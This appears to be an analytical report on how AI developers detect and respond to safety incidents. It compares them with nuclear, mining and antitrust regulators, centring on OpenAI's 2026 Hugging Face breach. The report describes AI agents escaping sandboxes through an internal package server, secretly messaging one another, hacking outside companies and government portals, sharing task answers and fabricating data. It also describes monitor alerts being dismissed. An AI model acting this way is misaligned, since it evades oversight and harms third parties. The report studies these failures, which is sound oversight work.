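Barkett and colleagues have better evidence for the mechanisms than for the idea that AI developers are drifting toward disaster. They chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Many organizations presumably work under the same pressures without ever having a disaster, and three disasters cannot show how common that is. Barkett and colleagues accept this, and also acknowledge that safety researchers' resignations and changes to safety policies are as consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions as with normalization.

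One proposed test uses the published revisions of developers' safety policies to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance. If it is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive. The test is sensible and outsiders could carry it out, but the results could be ambiguous. A competitor's new model is both a competitive move and new information about what AI can do, and a company may have good reason to loosen a rule that turned out to be too strict. It would help to ask what evidence the company cited for the change, and whether it had that evidence at the time.

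Anthropic's reports on earlier models had described milder forms of the recklessness behind its models' break-ins. Publishing such observations is better than hiding them, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. NASA's engineers had documented the O-ring erosion before the Challenger disaster. The harder question is whether anyone had decided in advance how much recklessness would delay a test or a release.

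### How AI developers respond to incidents

Studies of what AI companies do after an incident mostly cover what they announce. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three public collections of AI incidents. They used a language model to pick out the reported responses and classified those in 6,893 entries. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover many of the responses, so they added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries had at least one response in these categories.

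Those percentages do not show how often developers deny a problem, because the same group includes lawsuits and fines brought by others. The study also records only what the news reported, without checking whether a company did what it announced or whether it worked. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial leaves the hazard unfixed and slows the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need before they can act, so the harm may last longer.

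Richards and colleagues found that many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and operated the system. They also found tentative evidence that organizations harmed by AI received more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. A developer that responds thoroughly after its agent breaks into another company's servers may therefore respond less thoroughly when its AI harms a single user.

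Neither study follows developers over time to see whether those that respond more fully have fewer repeats. Such a study would be the AI equivalent of the research on cars and airlines, but it would be hard to do.

### How far the findings apply to AI

There is very little data on AI developers. Haunschild and Sullivan's main analysis used 1,781 observations, each covering one airline in one year. Six leading AI developers over three years would provide 18. Watching a single company doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer averages four incidents a year, then learns enough to cut that by 22%, the smaller of the two airline effects. If its exposure stays constant, an assessor would need about 75 years of records from before the change and 75 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. For a cut of 41%, the assessor would need about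 19 years on each side. Near misses and failures that testers deliberately provoke are far more numerous, so an assessor can detect a change in them much sooner.

Schulze, Barlow and Angus observe in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that most evidence of learning comes from settings where causes are fairly clear and failures are rare. Whether organizations learn when causes are obscure and failures are common is much less certain. AI development is often like this, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's flattery and Anthropic found with the Mythos 5 incident.

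Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is too new for the lessons of older disasters to apply. They argue that the technology industry shares conditions that preceded many of those disasters, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture in which nobody wants to hear bad news. Working out why a model misbehaved may still be harder than working out why a seal failed, but finding out whether staff raised a concern and what their managers did about it is no harder. Findings about organizations should therefore carry over to AI better than findings about how quickly engineers learn to remove a fault.

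Fast product turnover could help or hurt. Developers reuse data, code and test environments from one model to the next, much as carmakers share parts, so a lesson from one model can reach its successors quickly, but so will a flaw in the shared material. Engineers may also drop a safeguard from a new model because they no longer remember why it was added.

When developers' failures share a cause, it is harder to credit any one developer with an improvement. If the contractor that Anthropic and Meta shared repaired its test environments, both companies' records would improve even if neither had learned anything. Similarly, accident rates at the largest airlines fell as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps through better technology and regulation, while their own varied records of accidents made no difference. To see what a developer has learned for itself, an assessor can focus on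 failures of controls that only the developer runs, such as its approval rules and its response to alerts.

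## Signs of weak internal controls

Incidents that look unrelated can come from one weakness in how an organization works, such as a habit of closing warnings before finding their cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal method for finding such weaknesses. The method's categories help interpret the record of OpenAI, whose staff had several warnings before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

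### How the nuclear regulator finds shared weaknesses

When NRC inspectors write up a problem at a plant, they can tag it with a broad area of weakness: human performance, problem identification and resolution (how well the plant spots and fixes its own problems), or "safety conscious work environment" (whether staff feel free to raise concerns). A leaking valve and an outdated manual would get the same tag if the plant knew about both problems and did nothing.

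Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a plant has a "cross-cutting theme" if it collects 12 findings about problem identification and resolution, or 20 about human performance, within four quarters. NRC staff check for themes twice a year. When they first find one, they record it in a letter to the operator and review the operator's response. If the theme remains at the next assessment, they consider further inspection. At the third assessment in a row, they open a "cross-cutting issue" to formally notify the operator of the NRC's concern. Each assessment covers 12 months and overlaps the previous one by six, so three in a row span two years.

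For the work environment, one finding is enough to establish a theme if the problem affected more than one person. The NRC then normally waits for a fourth assessment before opening an issue, because these problems take longer to correct. If any issue persists, the NRC may ask the operator for an independent assessment of its safety culture, and senior officials may eventually meet the operator's board.

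The NRC counts findings for a whole site, not for each reactor. The equivalent for an AI developer is to count findings across all its models, so that releasing a new model does not reset the count.

Until May 2026, the NRC also counted narrower tags. Under the October 2024 version of its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, six findings with the same tag in four quarters made a theme. The NRC's *Aspects Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* (2019) lists 23 of these tags for routine inspections. "Evaluation" concerns whether a plant works out the causes and full extent of a problem. "Conservative bias" concerns whether staff go ahead only when an action is proven safe, rather than stopping only when it is proven unsafe. NASA had drifted to the second standard before the Challenger launch.

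The narrow tags suit AI developers better. An assessor will rarely have 12 separate findings about one developer, and an area as broad as human performance could link failures that have little in common. The NRC's numbers do not transfer at all, because they depend on inspectors watching a plant all year. Outsiders see only the AI incidents that become public, so three findings with the same narrow tag at a developer could be more worrying than six at a nuclear plant. Even at a nuclear plant, the tags are only a reason to look further. The NRC judges a plant's safety culture from assessments by qualified staff.

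### OpenAI's warnings before the breach

OpenAI published a chronology of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the open internet, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. Some of the agents were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
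|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory | No recorded response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and disallowed internet access |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found that agents had administrator control, rebuilt the server and blocked the flaws they knew of |
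| July 7 | Resumed hacking tests | Approved the restart |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No recorded response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | No recorded response |
| July 16–17 | – | Learned that Hugging Face had announced a breach, and asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Responded to a new alert, stopped the tests and made the link to Hugging Face |

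The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. This happened about six and a half weeks after the internal team's sighting and two weeks after the June 27 alert.

The delay may also have made the models' behavior worse. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that in one of the model's training runs, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and some earned rewards for it. The problem left unfixed in May was therefore probably part of the cause of the attack, as well as a missed warning.

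The test was also flawed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and its creators have said that some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that cannot succeed honestly has more reason to look for another way, so checking that tasks have solutions is a safety control as well as a way to improve measurement.

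An inspector using the NRC's narrow tags might put the June 27 decision under "conservative bias" and the July repairs under "evaluation". The internal team's sighting in May would probably fall under "identification", which covers reporting problems fully and on time. Because the tags differ, the three events would not have counted as a theme under the old rule. But all three concern how people responded to a warning, which is a narrower common factor than "poor security".

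### Later disclosures, pauses and reforms

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule announced at the same time. Automated monitors are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

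Another incident came out on September 4, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public about the incident.

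On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, a model looked for leaked access keys, then made up a company's earnings when it could not retrieve them. In others, models uploaded data to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. In another, agents used the message board on Artifactory to trade answers between training tasks that were supposed to be separate.

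A week later, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident at a second Australian agency on October 2.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

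This record contains several signs of weak internal controls. Each can have an innocent explanation, which the company's own records could usually confirm or rule out.

### Warnings that do not reach decision-makers

By the end of June, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen agents use Artifactory as a message board: the internal team that noticed it in May and the staff who investigated the June 27 alert. Yet by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the board or grasp its significance when the company made repairs in early July. If those leaders approved the July 7 restart, they did so without one of the most important facts.

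The staff who saw the notes may not have recognized them as an incident. Models in training often do strange things, and OpenAI says this kind of behavior does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security. A researcher could reasonably have regarded one agent's note to another as a curiosity, but it is harder to see disallowed internet access that way.

Messages and tickets from May would show what the team saw, whom it told and whether any rule required it to tell someone. If a rule existed and the team ignored it, the company has a problem with training or discipline. If there was no rule, the control was missing and the team may have done nothing wrong. If the team reported what it saw and a manager closed the report, the weakness is in management.

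Outsiders seldom see such records, but investigators may in this case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

### Flags that people overrule

The people who investigated the June 27 alert correctly traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff then advised that the run could continue. They may have reasoned that scanning a network is normal in a test of hacking ability. Security staff also have to dismiss most alerts, since stopping work for every one would make monitoring useless.

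The responders had confirmed that the activity was real and that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network, so they had little basis for dismissing the alert as a false alarm. They still had to judge whether the activity was dangerous. The on-call notes and the instructions for stopping a run would show whether staff had criteria for making that judgment, and whether they had the authority to stop the run without asking the research team.

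OpenAI's new rule reverses the burden of proof by pausing a run after an alert unless staff can show that the alert is false. If the rule had been in force on June 27, it should have stopped the test. But OpenAI describes the rule in connection with monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions, whereas the June alert came from a network security tool. An assessor should check that the rule covers alerts from both. The 35-second shutdown would not have helped on June 27 because nobody ordered one.

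Anthropic's human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments. Automated warnings are often wrong, so reviewers need to dismiss some of them. A developer can check those decisions by having someone else review a random sample without seeing the original decision. If reviewers dismissed 200 warnings and a second look at a random 50 of them found that 10 were valid, then about 40 of the 200 were probably valid, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 70. Running such checks regularly can help a developer catch a pattern of wrong dismissals before it leads to an incident.

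Employees also need a way to appeal when a colleague overrules them. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI employees who think the company should disclose an incident can now take the matter to senior leadership. This is useful, but it doesn't cover decisions about whether to stop a run. The NRC looks for a way to raise concerns that is independent of line management, and an appeal to senior leadership does not meet that standard. An assessor could ask how many appeals employees have made and how many succeeded. If there have been none, employees may have had no disagreements, or they may have been afraid to appeal.

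### Fixes that close one path

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed a shared password-like credential from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and limited the requests agents could make. On July 6, the rebuilt server blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. Agents then used a separate flaw, which neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, to reach the internet less than 48 hours after the server came back online.

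The three refusals were very weak evidence that the repair worked. Even if they had been independent trials of the same method, they would be consistent with that method succeeding as much as 63% of the time. They also gave no indication of what agents would do after a day of looking for other methods.

OpenAI could not patch a flaw it did not know about, and it promptly reported the first one to the software's maker. But it already knew that agents were searching Artifactory for ways out and had found more than one. To address the wider problem, OpenAI would have had to ask why the server that supplied the agents could reach the internet at all, and keep the tests closed until someone had answered. The NRC's "evaluation" tag covers this kind of problem.

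The notes from the July 5 and 6 response would show whether the engineers considered the wider problem or only the flaws they already knew about. If they considered the wider problem and wrote down why they thought the remaining risk was acceptable, they made a mistake within a working process. If the notes only list the known flaws and when each was fixed, the process itself was too narrow.

The cleanup after the breach had a smaller gap of the same kind. By July 23, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down every job that used the affected family of models. On July 29, the company found another version still in use and shut that down too. This suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where its models were running, although missing one version is forgivable in a hurried response. An assessor can easily request and test such a list.

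### Discovery by outsiders

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it did so as a possible victim. OpenAI helped trace the break-in only after an alert about its own systems on July 19. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, contacted Hugging Face again and established the connection.

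On July 29, the contractor Irregular also had to tell OpenAI about an unrelated break-in, in which models had exploited a real website during a test. An incorrect setting in Irregular's test environment caused the break-in.

If a developer had evidence of an incident and nobody looked at it, that is a stronger sign of weak controls than an outsider discovering the incident first. An outsider may be first even when the developer was careful, because victims watch their own systems and a contractor is naturally the first to notice a mistake in an environment it runs. Stored network records would show whether OpenAI had logged the outgoing traffic between July 8 and July 13, and access records would show whether anyone had opened the logs.

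The wiki case is different because outsiders revealed an incident that OpenAI had known about for weeks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. OpenAI responded that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehavior. That is a fair point about the law, since Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project observed in Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. But OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face incident within a day, even without a clear standard. Emails about whether to disclose the wiki case would show why the company treated it differently.

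OpenAI found the two Australian incidents through its own reviews, which counts in its favor. But the reviews also show that it could find such incidents once it looked, which raises the question of why it had not looked earlier.

### Late notice

OpenAI's delays varied greatly from one incident to another.

| Incident | Occurred | OpenAI knew | Affected party knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
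| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Australian health statistics portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | September 23 |
| New South Wales fire records | June | By October 1 | October 1 | October 2 |

The June 18 date comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that the agents took aggregate statistics and internal file names from the portal, and that OpenAI found no sign that they had seen patient records. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company notified officials through a general email address.

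OpenAI did not learn of the health portal intrusion until six to eleven weeks after it happened, and then took another ten days to six weeks to tell the government. The second delay is harder to excuse, because by August the company already knew from the Hugging Face breach how serious such an intrusion could be.

A developer may need time to confirm what happened, since a hasty notice could name the wrong victim or cause needless alarm. That would explain some delay, but not why OpenAI reported an intrusion into a government system to a general inbox. The relevant records are those showing when OpenAI's staff first identified the site as a government one and what they did between then and September 10. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. *OpenAI apologizes for agents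 breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company also accepted that it should have notified the government sooner.

OpenAI's new disclosure procedure may not prevent a similar delay. The company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, are allowed more time. The Australian incidents would probably have counted as complex, and those are the cases that people outside the company most need to know about. A publication deadline also doesn't guarantee that victims hear first. An assessor should therefore look for a separate deadline for notifying victims, starting when the developer has good reason to think that someone was affected.

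### Explanations that change

In its August report, OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. Three weeks later it disclosed the six incidents, in which models in other settings had also used unauthorized channels and looked for leaked keys. The breach may still have been unusually severe, but the behavior behind it was more common than the August wording suggests, as OpenAI's findings about its training runs had already indicated.

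Anthropic's account of the break-ins by its models changed. In July, the company pointed to an incorrect network setting. In its September assessment, it added that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behavior misaligned. The two explanations are compatible, but correcting the setting would fix only the problem identified in July. The behavior described in September also calls for changes to the models.

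Changing an explanation is often a good sign, because investigators learn more as they go. Anthropic had found a fourth incident and studied the transcripts more closely between its explanations. A company that never revised its first account would be more worrying. A revision is a concern if the company already knew the fuller explanation when it published the simpler one, which dated drafts and internal findings would show. If a company revises its account only after outsiders produce new evidence, its next account also deserves less trust.

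### Broken commitments

A broken commitment can be strong evidence of weak internal controls, but it is often unclear what the company promised. OpenAI's frontier governance framework, for example, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from models circumventing oversight. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype, so OpenAI could argue that the framework did not cover the test. A critic could reply that escaping a sandbox is the kind of circumvention the framework is meant to cover. A written decision about whether the framework applied would be good evidence if OpenAI made it before the test, but much weaker evidence if it came afterwards.

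The research model that gained internet access in September presents a similar problem. The incident came within four weeks of August 26, when OpenAI described technical controls that would prohibit its high-risk jobs from reaching the internet directly or indirectly. OpenAI may not have finished installing the controls, since Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many jobs stayed paused until the company could move them to upgraded environments.

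A dated list of environments, with the controls active in each on September 20, would show whether the model was in an upgraded environment or an old one. If the environment was upgraded, the new controls failed. Otherwise, someone had allowed a capable model to run in an old environment after the company had decided that such environments were unsafe. OpenAI did respond better than it had in June, stopping work on its most capable models for 11 days even though the access was limited.

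### What METR found, and what it could not check

Independent reviews should help settle such questions, but their value depends on what reviewers are allowed to examine. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face incident. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Greenblatt (2026) describes the investigation's limits in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and paid nothing for the work. Nearly all the data came from those seven days. The agreement covered what the agents did and why, but excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how OpenAI investigated it and whether the planned fixes were adequate. The investigators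 did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and did not check its claims.

The investigation is therefore strong evidence about the models but almost no evidence about the company's controls. The internal team's sighting in May, the June 27 decision and the early July repairs all fell outside the period it covered. The public depends on OpenAI's account of those events. That account is credible where it is unflattering, since a company has little reason to invent a missed warning, but OpenAI chose which warnings to include.

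In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

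That last finding is important because it comes from reviewers who saw more than the public did, and it was unfavorable to the company that gave them access. But outsiders cannot examine the withheld examples or judge how serious they are. A similar problem arose in November, when METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

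METR examined Anthropic's monitoring and criticized it, but its agreement with OpenAI did not let it assess OpenAI's safeguards, so these reviews do not show that Anthropic's controls are worse than OpenAI's. A developer that opens its controls to review will receive more criticism than one that does not, just as a developer that searches its records will find more incidents. Before comparing two reviews, an assessor should check how their terms of reference differ.

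### OpenAI's explanation

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the incidents happened because models had become capable faster than the company expected and because it lacked some of the security controls needed to catch their misbehavior.

The point about capabilities is somewhat persuasive. OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and the agents found previously unreported flaws in widely used software. Controls designed for clumsy attempts by single agents could have been reasonable in spring but inadequate by July.

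ExploitGym was meant to measure how well the models could hack, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the result would show their full ability. A laboratory testing a model of unknown ability should design its containment for the most capable the model might turn out to be. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a large share of the recent incidents.

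OpenAI's own experiments weaken the argument further. When it repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by more than 99% in some preliminary runs. Using those protections in July would have distorted the company's measurements, but it could have used a monitor that alerted staff without interfering with the agents. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Like Anthropic's new monitors, however, it was tested on a case the company already knew about. An extra alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the alert on June 27.

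Unexpected capabilities also cannot explain how people handled information they already had, such as why the internal team's sighting did not reach leaders or why the notice to Australia went to a general inbox in September. Surprise might explain the technical failures, and the best evidence would be any forecasts OpenAI made before the tests. If the model went much further than its researchers had predicted in writing, the company was surprised. If they had expected a model this strong, or had made no forecast, the explanation is much less convincing.

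## How regulators respond when defects repeat

If a regulator treats a company's fifth failure like its first, the company has little reason to look for the cause. Most regulators therefore decide in advance how much to escalate their response when failures recur. They raise fines, inspect more closely, restrict what the company may do, or have an outsider supervise it.

### The enforcement pyramid

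*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes the idea behind most of these systems. It presents a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's license and finally revocation. Each level is narrower than the one below because the regulator should need it less often. When the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

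Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator that punishes everyone from the start wastes effort on companies that would have complied anyway, and makes them less willing to share information. But some companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Starting with persuasion can work with both kinds of company if they believe the regulator can and will impose harsher penalties. Penalties therefore need to rise in steps small enough that the next one is always a believable threat. If a regulator can impose only a small fine or a permanent shutdown, managers can reasonably guess that they will only have to pay the fine.

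The approach also depends on the regulator noticing that a failure is a repeat. Starting at the lowest level makes little sense when a single failure could be catastrophic, so regulators of hazardous industries often skip levels after a severe first event.

### Larger fines

OSHA sets a basic fine for a repeat violation according to how dangerous the new violation is, then multiplies it. Under the OSHA manual's penalty chapter, an employer with more than 250 employees pays five times the basic fine for a first repeat and ten times for a second. Smaller employers pay two times and then five times, although OSHA can raise the multiplier to ten if it thinks a higher fine is needed to deter them. Repeat offenders can still get the discount for small size but lose the other usual discounts, including up to 25% for good faith and 20% for a clean record.

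In its memo on this year's penalties, OSHA (2026) sets the basic amount for the most dangerous violations at $16,550 and the maximum for a repeat at $165,514. A company with 1,000 employees would pay $16,550 for a first violation of this kind, $82,750 for the first repeat and $165,500 for the second. OSHA can add 20% if the employer has had a final citation for a similarly dangerous violation in the past five years. That would raise the fine for the first repeat to $99,300, but the maximum would limit the increase for the second to $14. The fine for a third repeat could not exceed the maximum either, unless OSHA took the unusual step of fining the company separately for each instance.

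Leaving a hazard unfixed can cost more than letting it return. The penalty for failure to abate is up to $16,550 a day, normally for no more than 30 days. That comes to $496,500, three times the maximum for a repeat.

The European Commission bases fines in competition cases on the company's sales. According to a Commission fact sheet (European Commission, 2011), the fine starts at up to 30% of annual sales of the products concerned, multiplied by the number of years the infringement lasted. Cartel members pay a further 15% to 25% of annual sales. The Commission then adjusts the total for aggravating and mitigating factors and caps it at 10% of the company's turnover.

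Before 2006, the European Commission usually raised a company's fine by 50% for earlier similar infringements, however many there were, according to Crowell's *European Commission Revises Guidelines for Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases*. The Commission's guidelines, last amended that year, now allow an increase of up to 100% for each earlier infringement, and they also count infringements found by national authorities applying EU competition law.

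Suppose a cartel member sold €200 million of the product a year for four years, and the Commission sets both percentages at 15%. The basic fine is €150 million, made up of €120 million for the four years and €30 million for taking part in a cartel. One earlier infringement could double this to €300 million, and two could triple it to €450 million. If the company's turnover is €4 billion, the cap limits the fine to €400 million.

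The Commission doesn't always impose increases that large. The law firm Fieldfisher reports that in a 2007 decision on a chloroprene rubber cartel, the Commission increased the fines of the energy company ENI by 60% and Bayer by 50%. Fieldfisher also describes an odd case from 2006, in which the Commission added 50% to Bayer's fine for a synthetic rubber cartel that ran from 1996 to 2002, even though the earlier decision against Bayer dated from December 2001, when the cartel was nearly over. The EU courts have ruled that an increase should apply only if most of the new infringement came after the earlier decision. Posner had the same concern about notice in the Caterpillar case. ENI, which had two much older decisions against it, also received a 50% increase in the 2006 case. The EU's General Court canceled ENI's increase in 2011 because the Commission had not adequately shown that the same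 business was behind the earlier infringements.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), American judges use a points system to sentence companies convicted of federal crimes. The judge sets a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offense, then calculates a culpability score that determines the range of multipliers for that fine. Every company starts with a score of 5. An earlier conviction for similar misconduct adds one point if it came less than ten years before the new offense, or two points if less than five. It takes at least two civil or administrative rulings on similar misconduct to have the same effect.

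The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) raised the base fine for a level 30 offense from $20 million to $25 million for offenses committed since November 1, 2026. With a culpability score of 5, the fine would be between $25 million and $50 million. A similar conviction three years earlier would raise the score to 7 and the range to $35 million to $70 million.

| | No earlier similar violation | One | Two |
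|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety, most dangerous violation, 1,000 employees | $16,550 | $82,750 | $165,500 |
| EU cartel, €200 million in annual sales for four years | €150 million | Up to €300 million | Up to €400 million (capped) |
| US federal crime, level 30, convictions within five years | $25–50 million | $35–70 million | $35–70 million |

The workplace scale is by far the steepest, but it starts so low that it would hardly matter to a large company. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover the maximum repeat fine about every nine minutes. The sentencing scale is much flatter. A second earlier conviction doesn't change the range of fines, though a judge can consider it when choosing a fine within that range.

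Self-reporting can matter more than history under the sentencing guidelines. A company that promptly reports its own offense before disclosure is imminent, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility has five points taken off its score. If the repeat offender in the example did this, its score would be 2 and its fine would be $10 million to $20 million, less than that of a first offender that stayed silent. Its record would still increase its fine compared with a first offender that reported itself, which would pay only $1.25 million to $5 million.

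A company usually cannot escape its record by reorganizing, because the guidelines attribute the history of a business to whatever legal entity now runs it. But if a company has separately managed lines of business, only the record of the line that committed the new offense counts. An AI developer with several largely independent divisions could in principle commit a similar offense in each without any division counting as a repeat offender.

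### Closer scrutiny in the nuclear industry

The NRC responds to problems at a nuclear plant mainly by inspecting it more. It finds problems through inspections and through performance data that operators submit every quarter. It rates each problem's importance for safety as Green (very low), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). These ratings determine which column the plant falls under in a table called the Action Matrix. In the table, "licensee" means the plant's operator and "cornerstone" means an area of safety, such as emergency preparedness. This is a simplified version of the matrix that the NRC issued in May 2026.

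| Column | Trigger | NRC response | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green ratings, or White problems the operator found itself | Routine inspections | – |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any other White ratings | Extra inspection of the operator's analysis of the causes | Pass the inspection |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow | Wider inspection, with the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends; public meeting | Pass the inspection |
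| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Broad inspection covering safety culture; meeting with the commissioners; possible orders, up to a shutdown | Pass the inspection and carry out written commitments |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | No reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | Shutdown order | Satisfy the NRC under a separate process for restarting plants |

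Another column in the NRC's matrix covers plants that have already shut down because of serious problems but do not belong in column 5. A single Red rating moves a plant straight from column 1 to column 4.

A plant cannot leave a column just by waiting. If its data on equipment failures turn White in spring and return to Green in summer, it stays in column 2 until it passes the extra inspection, because the numbers may have improved without anyone fixing the cause. An operator in column 4 must also commission an outside assessment of its safety culture. According to the NRC's manual, real improvement at such a plant typically takes longer than several quarters. For up to two years after a plant leaves column 4, the agency can continue some extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of additional inspection.

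The matrix is better at catching simultaneous problems than recurring ones, even though column 4 has "repetitive" in its name. Two Yellow findings open in the same quarter put a plant in column 4, even if the operator resolves one before the NRC finalizes the other. But if the operator resolves one Yellow finding, passes the inspection and receives another a year later, the plant only goes back to column 3, because closed findings no longer count. The NRC relies on cross-cutting issues and its judgment about column 5 to catch failures that recur over longer periods. Its examples of unacceptable performance include a pattern of management failing to prevent significant problems from recurring.

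The NRC has recently made the matrix more lenient toward repeated minor problems. Several White findings could once move a plant to column 3, but now it stays in column 2 however many it has. The commissioners approved this change in January, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), and also stopped counting White problems that operators find themselves. Not counting those problems has a clear benefit, since it removes a reason not to look for them. Keeping plants in column 2 is harder to defend as a way of detecting weak controls, because a run of minor failures may be the only warning before a serious one.

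The NRC argues that plants have become much safer. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) cites clear evidence of improvement since 2000 and says that this year's changes, together with earlier and proposed ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The commissioners told staff that any cuts must still allow the agency to spot declines as early as possible. But with fewer inspection hours, a drop in findings after 2026 will be weaker evidence of safety.

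### The mining pattern rule

Since 1977, US law has allowed the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to order people out of mines with a pattern of "significant and substantial" violations, meaning those reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury or illness. The eCFR's *Pattern criteria* require MSHA to review every mine's record for such a pattern at least once a year. Besides ordinary citations, reviewers consider orders over uncorrected hazards, orders over imminent dangers, and violations caused by an "unwarrantable failure" to comply, which means conduct worse than ordinary negligence.

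MSHA sets the numerical thresholds separately from the rule. Under the 2010 criteria published by the U.S. Department of Labor, a computer screened the latest 12 months of data for every mine. To meet the criteria, a mine had to have a poor overall record and either at least five serious violations of the same standard or at least two caused by an unwarrantable failure. The second test meant that a mine could qualify on evidence about how it was managed, without repeated violations of the same standard.

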